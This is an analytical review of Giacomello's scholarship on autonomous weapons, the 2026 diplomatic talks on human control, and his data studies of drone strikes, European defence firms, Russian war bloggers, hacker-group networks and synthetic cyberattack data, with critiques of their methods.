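Giacomello wrote about the security of privately owned infrastructure and left the chapters on AI and drones to others. Sarah Kreps and Sarah Maxey describe two views of drones. Pessimists fear that killing from a distance makes the public less watchful and weakens ethical and legal limits on force. Optimists reply that a drone is just another platform, one that carries less than other aircraft and cannot hold territory or win a war. In their chapter on autonomous weapons, Luigi Martino and Federica Merenda point out that states have not agreed on a definition of these weapons, which makes it difficult to write laws about them.

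### The argument that autonomous war is coming

Giacomello (2021), in *The War of “Intelligent” Machines May Be Inevitable*, went further than the book. The article appeared in the journal *Peace Review*, and its abstract gives an argument with three premises:

1. Machines are superior to people in speed, focus and similar qualities.
2. If a link lets a commander communicate with a machine, an enemy can use the link to break into the machine. Giacomello's motto for this is "if there is a link, there is a way".
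3. Autocracies have a questionable morality when strategy conflicts with human life, especially the lives of enemies.

Together, he argues, these explain why war between fully autonomous machines may soon become inevitable.

The claim about speed is true, but how much speed matters depends on the task. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds to fire back, and waiting for a person to approve each shot could lose the ship. An army that wants to destroy a bridge can usually wait for an officer to look at the picture. Speed also does not improve judgement, since a machine that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier will attack it just as quickly. Speed is therefore a much stronger reason to automate some decisions, mostly defensive ones, than to automate the rest.

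The claim about links is the most original of the three, because people usually defend human control as a safeguard, while Giacomello treats it as a weakness that an enemy can exploit. Conway mentions intelligence reports that al-Qaeda was interested in disabling the satellite links and remote controls of American drones.

Even so, the motto is too strong, because it leaves out how much it costs to find a way in, which is what Giacomello asked about terrorists in 2004. States have more money and more skilled staff than the group he imagined, but good encryption can still make taking over a drone much harder than shooting it down. Jamming it is easier, because an enemy who cannot read or forge a commander's signals may still be able to drown them out with noise. A weapon that needs no signals can carry on despite the jamming. The argument would be stronger if it relied on jamming, although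 engineers can partly solve that problem too by having a drone trail an optical fibre, which radio noise does not affect.

An enemy can still interfere with a machine whose link to its commander has been cut, by tampering with its software before launch or deceiving its sensors during the flight. The description of Giacomello's 2017 ISODARCO course had already warned of both dangers. Without the link, the commander also cannot call off a mistaken attack.

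The remark about autocracies explains why some state might go first, but not why the others would follow. The argument also needs a premise about competition. "My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics", a 2016 article on the website War on the Rocks, provides one in a passage quoted in *Autonomous weapons*, a message to an Italian mailing list. The passage describes two combatants in "a sort of prisoner's dilemma", who must each choose between full autonomy and human control. Both might prefer that everyone keep human control. But neither knows what the other will do, and each fears being the only one with slow human operators, so both choose autonomy.

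Given this premise, the premise about autocracies matters less, because two democracies that distrusted each other would face the same choice. Autocrats also have their own reason for caution, since a ruler who fears a coup or an accidental war may not want weapons that act without orders. The dilemma holds only if autonomous weapons win battles. If they often hit the wrong target, a state could do better by keeping its human operators, whatever its rival does.

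The three premises make it likely that some states will use autonomous weapons for some tasks, but they do not show that a war of fully autonomous machines is inevitable. "Inevitable" is a surprising word from a scholar who had tested, with Mendez, the hypothesis that "politics matters", although "may soon become" softens the claim. The evidence since 2021 does not settle whether the claim is right. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts, but not widely.

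Giacomello's prediction does not imply approval. The remark about the morality of autocracies is a criticism, and a person can expect a war while hoping to prevent it. The prediction can still do harm, because officials who are certain their rivals will build such weapons have a reason to build them first. The Italian who posted the War on the Rocks passage thought the same rhetoric had driven the nuclear arms race.

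### Human control and the diplomats

The most direct reply to Giacomello is a chapter in the book he edited, *Technology and International Relations*. In it, the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini argue for meaningful human control, the requirement that people keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough power over it, to answer for its use. They appeal to humanitarian law, to responsibility for what a weapon does, and to the principle that a moral agent should make the decision to attack. They want international law to include a general principle of human control, and they propose a method for judging how far the main types of weapon meet it.

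Tamburrini (2018), in *Per la messa al bando delle armi autonome* (For a Ban on Autonomous Weapons), begins by describing a converging push towards autonomy on land, at sea and in the air, which extends to recognising and engaging targets. He and Giacomello see much the same facts, and Tamburrini takes them as a reason to ban the weapons.

Amoroso and Tamburrini call their approach "differentiated and prudential". A differentiated rule can answer the argument from speed, since it could let a ship's defences fire automatically at missiles but still require a person to approve an attack on a town. The argument from communication links is harder to answer. A weapon that needs a person's approval depends on a link that the enemy can jam, and if it breaks off the attack whenever it loses contact, jamming will often defeat it. A state might accept this weakness if its rivals did too, so the question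 becomes a matter for diplomacy.

Their latest attempt achieved little. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted them to start negotiating an agreement that year. They agreed only to "elaborate" an instrument, with government experts due to report in 2028. The resulting rules could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

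The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations all week and that the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. According to ABC News, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on limits.

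These positions partly support Giacomello's forecast and count against his explanation. States are keeping the option of autonomous weapons open, as he expected. But several of the states resisting a treaty are democracies. Like Russia, they have strong armed forces or dangerous neighbours, so competition explains their resistance better than the morals of autocrats do.

China, the autocracy with the most advanced AI, has even endorsed human control in principle. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the Chinese account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America,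 2026) reports that this agreement did not appear in any written statement from the talks.

An unwritten promise is hard to enforce, and being "involved" is a much weaker standard than "meaningful control". A commander who switches on an autonomous weapon and lets it choose its own targets is involved in the decision to use it. On that reading, both governments could keep their promise and still fight the kind of war Giacomello predicted.

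## Data on drones, defence firms, war bloggers and hackers

Giacomello's warnings about cyberterrorism and autonomous war rest mostly on reasoning about what an attacker would want. Since 2020 he has also published several data-based studies, usually with colleagues who know programming or statistics. Governments, arms companies and hackers hide much of what researchers want to know, so he and his co-authors counted what they could see, such as news reports of drone strikes or the industries that hackers attack. None of these studies measures how armies or hackers use AI. Only one, from 2025, uses a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT.

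### Drone strikes

The United States kept its data on drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia secret, so the New America Foundation, an American think tank, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London each compiled their own, mainly from news reports. In *Crystal Clear* (2021), Giacomello and Damiano Martinelli, who works for the Rome defence electronics company ELT, asked whether the two databases agree well enough for scholars to rely on them. Their method, which they call "data triangulation", is based on the idea that a researcher can trust two independent sources more if they agree.

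The organisations counted strikes and deaths differently. New America required two credible sources for each strike and treated attacks in the same area within two hours as one. The Bureau counted strikes separately if they were more than an hour or more than two miles apart. New America divided the dead into militants, civilians and unknowns. The Bureau did not count militants, because it considered the word politically charged and found no accepted legal definition. If a single source gave a precise number of civilian deaths, the Bureau recorded a range from zero to that number.

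| 2002 to early 2018 | New America | Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 660 | 617 |
| People killed | 3,455–5,119 | 3,428–5,338 |
| Civilians killed | 303–367 | 495–1,093 |

The totals are close, but the Bureau's upper figure for civilians is three times New America's. Giacomello and Martinelli also compared the databases strike by strike. Of 705 strikes, 143 had the same date, place and casualty figures in both, 414 had the same date and place but different casualties, and 148 appeared in only one. In Pakistan, where most of the strikes took place, the two organisations agreed on date and place 92% of the time. But the 72 Pakistani strikes with identical figures included only three civilian deaths, so the databases hardly ever agreed exactly about a strike that killed civilians.

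This matters for the most politically sensitive number in the article, the ratio of civilians to militants killed. For Pakistan, Giacomello and Martinelli calculate 10 to 13 civilians per 100 militants from New America's data and 25 to 27 from the Bureau's. Both ranges are too narrow. To estimate the lowest number of militants in the Bureau's data, they subtracted the highest number of civilians from the lowest total. They then divided the lowest number of civilians by the result, so they used two contradictory civilian counts in the same ratio. Dividing the highest civilian figure by the lowest militant figure, and the lowest civilian figure by the highest militant figure, gives a range of 12 to 57 for the Bureau and 8 to 16 for New America.

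Their finding that the ratio fell over time is more reliable, because it appears in both databases and the change is large. In 2006, two strikes in Pakistan killed roughly 90 to 100 civilians and almost nobody else. Giacomello and Martinelli interpret the decline as a sign that the strikes became more accurate, though more cautious orders or changes in reporting could also have lowered the ratio. People controlled these drones remotely, so the data cannot show whether an autonomous weapon would do better or worse.

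I'm less sure the two sources are independent, since both organisations relied on the press and may often have read the same reports.

The Bureau also used charity reports, government documents and interviews with people on the ground, according to its page *About the Drones team*. Neither database can include a strike that nobody reported, but the official account was less reliable. According to Airwars' *Bureau of Investigative Journalism*, the Bureau showed that the CIA's claims of zero civilian harm were false.

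### Defence firms

Giacomello and Preka (2023), in *Sources of strength*, tried to map where Europe's defence companies are and who owns them. They hoped the map would later help to show whether companies near one another share technology more readily. Oltion Preka teaches data analysis at Bologna. The European Investment Bank paid for the research. The article opens a special issue of *Defence Studies*. The issue's editors, Giacomello, Eriksson and the political scientist Francesco Giumelli (2023), summarise its articles and main conclusions in the preface, *Sources of strength*.

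Between October 2019 and March 2020, Giacomello and Preka collected the membership lists of national defence industry associations. They mostly used web scraping, in which a program copies information from web pages, but copied the lists for Norway, Spain, Greece and Denmark by hand. Their combined list had more than 3,000 companies in 20 countries. They also surveyed the companies about innovation, but too few replied for them to use the results.

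Britain had about 1,200 companies, roughly as many as the next six countries together. France had almost 400, Germany 243, the Netherlands 182, the Czech Republic 165 and Italy about 120. In most countries the companies clustered around the capital and in the richest industrial regions. Germany was the main exception, with its largest cluster around Munich.

These numbers show where companies have their headquarters, which is often not where they make weapons. KNDS, formed by a German and a French tank manufacturer, has its head office in Amsterdam. Giacomello and Preka suspect that low taxes explain much of the high Dutch figure. A small supplier of parts also counts as much as BAE Systems, which earned over $20 billion from defence in 2019. Britain may lead partly because its association has more small members.

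The ownership data cover only the largest companies. Giacomello and Preka found only three that were truly European, meaning that they crossed national borders: Airbus, KNDS and the missile maker MBDA. In Britain, the largest shareholder of a major defence company typically held between 4% and 12%. On the continent, a state or a family often had control. The Dassault family, for example, owned 62% of the Dassault group, which owned about a quarter of Thales, which owned about 35% of the shipbuilder Naval Group. Such owners can block a foreign merger, and Giacomello and Preka conclude that the European industry remains fragmented.

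Other researchers see a more mixed picture. In *Beyond Fragmentation*, Béraud-Sudreau and Scarazzato (2023) use their own mapping to qualify the common view that the industry is fragmented. *Critical appraisal*, an assessment of the special issue by the Italian research institute IAI, finds both consolidation and fragmentation.

Giacomello and Preka's data do not support their claim that proximity "does appear to lead to greater integration". They did not measure cooperation between neighbouring companies, and the clusters they found exist alongside weak integration across borders. They mention AI only once, observing that large defence companies like to buy small ones working on AI, cyber security, nanotechnology or data analysis, but they do not count these purchases. Their list of companies predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so it cannot show which have grown or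 appeared since.

### Russian war bloggers

After the invasion, Giacomello also studied Russia's military bloggers, who post on public channels on the messaging service Telegram. They support the war, but some criticise how the defence ministry fights it. The most popular channel in the study, Yuri Podolyaka's, had 2.75 million subscribers in February 2023. Albertini, Giacomello and Zinnatullin (2025) write in *Russian military bloggers* that the Russian leadership uses the posts and the reactions to them to gauge and shape public opinion. Marco Albertini is Giacomello's colleague at Bologna's Computational Social Science Center. Aidar Zinnatullin, who works at a German university, wrote the software and the first draft.

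They downloaded 448,742 posts from 21 channels, which they chose from a list by Russian investigative journalists and from statistics on subscribers and citations. The oldest post dates from November 2016. They analysed 293,954 posts from 21 February 2022 to 17 October 2023, a period that includes the mutiny and death of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary group.

To find out what the bloggers wrote about, Albertini and colleagues used topic modelling. The software looks for words that tend to occur in the same posts, puts them into groups and estimates how much of each post belongs to each group. The researchers decide how many groups there should be, in this case 15, and read sample posts to name them. Missile and drone attacks on cities had the largest share, at 13%. Reports from the front and the destruction of Western weapons each had 9%, and raising money for soldiers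 had 5%. (The article's text nevertheless calls reports from the front the most popular topic.)

The topic names can be misleading. The main words in "Denazification Discourse", for example, include "victory", "flag", "homeland" and "brother", which could equally describe ordinary patriotism. The English word list also translates *khokhol*, an insulting word for a Ukrainian, as "Russian", so the Russian text is a better source for studying hostility towards Ukrainians.

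Bawa, Kursuncu and colleagues (2025), in *Telegram as a Battlefield*, collected far more posts, with 4.1 million from 404 pro-Kremlin channels and 1.1 million from 114 anti-Kremlin ones. The Bologna collection is smaller but concentrates on prominent bloggers and continues through Prigozhin's mutiny. Albertini and colleagues suggest using it to compare rival camps, such as Wagner's supporters and state television reporters. This will be harder because they removed the channels' names and identifiers from the public files to protect privacy.

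The posts record what the bloggers noticed about military technology and what they wanted their readers to believe. A post about a destroyed tank is one side's claim, so counting such posts does not show how many tanks Ukraine lost. The data include views, replies and forwards, so researchers can see which weapons attracted attention, but not whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

### Hacker groups

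Giacomello has studied whether hacker groups that attack governments and companies work alone or help one another. He wrote the first version of the study with Antonio Iovanella, a network specialist at a university in Rome, and Luigi Martino, who had contributed to the 2021 book on technology. The computer scientist Michele Colajanni joined them for the 2025 conference paper. The figures here come from the first version, in *A Small World of Bad Guys* (Giacomello, Iovanella and Martino, 2023).

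The study uses network analysis, which represents relationships as points, called nodes, and the links between them. In a hypothetical example, group A has attacked banks and hospitals, group B hospitals and power companies, group C only power companies, and group D only hotels. If two groups are linked when they have attacked the same industry, A is linked to B, and B to C. A and C are therefore two steps apart, and D has no links.

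In a "small world" network, nodes form tight clusters, yet it takes only a few steps to get from almost any node to any other. The idea goes back to the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiment in the 1960s, the source of the phrase "six degrees of separation". Researchers test for it with two measures. The clustering coefficient, *C*, is the share of a node's neighbours that also have links to each other, averaged over the network. The average shortest path, *L*, is the typical number of steps between two nodes. They compare both with the averages for random networks:

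*S* = (*C* / *C*random) / (*L* / *L*random)

A network counts as a small world if *S* is greater than 1.

Giacomello and colleagues took their data from ATT&CK, a public database of hacking groups and methods run by MITRE, an American non-profit. Using the same rule as in the example, they found 1,875 links among 128 groups. The average path was 1.65 steps, the clustering coefficient was 0.66 and *S* was 4.11. They concluded that the groups form a small world and probably cooperate. Colajanni, Giacomello and colleagues (2025) made a stronger claim in *An Empirical Assessment of Hacker Groups Behaviour in Cyber-attacks*, writing that hacker groups often "consult, coordinate, and assist one another".

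The data do not show this, because a link means only that two groups attacked the same industry, and they may never have had any contact. The rule also creates clusters by itself. Fifty-three of the groups had attacked governments, so each is automatically linked to the other 52. That makes 1,378 links, almost three quarters of all the links in the network, just because governments are a popular target. Random networks do not contain such a block, so a high value of *S* is unsurprising.

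The same problem affects the claim by Giacomello and colleagues that "going alone" leads to failure or irrelevance. They inferred this from finding no group that attacked many industries but had few links. But a group that attacks many industries will almost always share some of those industries with other groups, even if it has never communicated with them.

A fairer test would shuffle the targets among the groups, without changing how many industries each group attacks or how many groups attack each industry, and then check whether the real network is still unusually clustered compared with the shuffled versions. Even that would only show that groups choose similar targets. Two groups using the same rare malware would be better evidence of contact, although one group could have bought or stolen it.

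The network is more useful for showing which targets face the same attackers. Government is the most common target, followed by defence, targeted by 24 groups, and finance, targeted by 23. The network is a poor guide to which countries hack most, because ATT&CK covers only groups from outside the United States. The data attribute 78 active groups to China, 18 to Iran and 17 to Russia.

### Teaching and synthetic data

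Giacomello and Preka (2020) also wanted political science students to be able to do this kind of work. In *The “Social” Side of Big Data*, they argue that much of the world's new data comes from people using computers, so social scientists should be well placed to analyse it. They blame political science departments for staying in their "comfort zone" and leaving graduates without the skills employers want.

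Their answer was an optional 20-hour course at Bologna, which they had developed since 2015. About 40 students took it in spring 2019. They had no programming experience and learned Python by writing code along with their teachers. In one exercise they compared Donald Trump's and Hillary Clinton's tweets before and after the 2018 American midterm elections. They then worked in pairs on a short research paper about any subject they could find suitable data for. A few months later, Giacomello and Preka used Python themselves to collect the lists of defence companies.

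Their most direct use of AI is in a short conference abstract, *Developing Synthetic Data For Cybersecurity Policies* (Giacomello and Preka, 2025). Good data on cyberattacks are scarce, partly because victims and security companies keep them private, so Giacomello and Preka tried to produce artificial records that resemble real ones. They turned each row of a table of 3,388 publicly reported attacks into text, then used the text to further train a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight language model. In preliminary results, the model generated new rows that approximated the statistical patterns of the originals without exposing sensitive information.

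Artificial records could help researchers test software or share examples without identifying a victim, but they are much less useful for estimating how common an attack is. If hospitals report attacks more often than banks, a model trained on those reports will probably generate too many attacks on hospitals, and generating more records will not correct the error.
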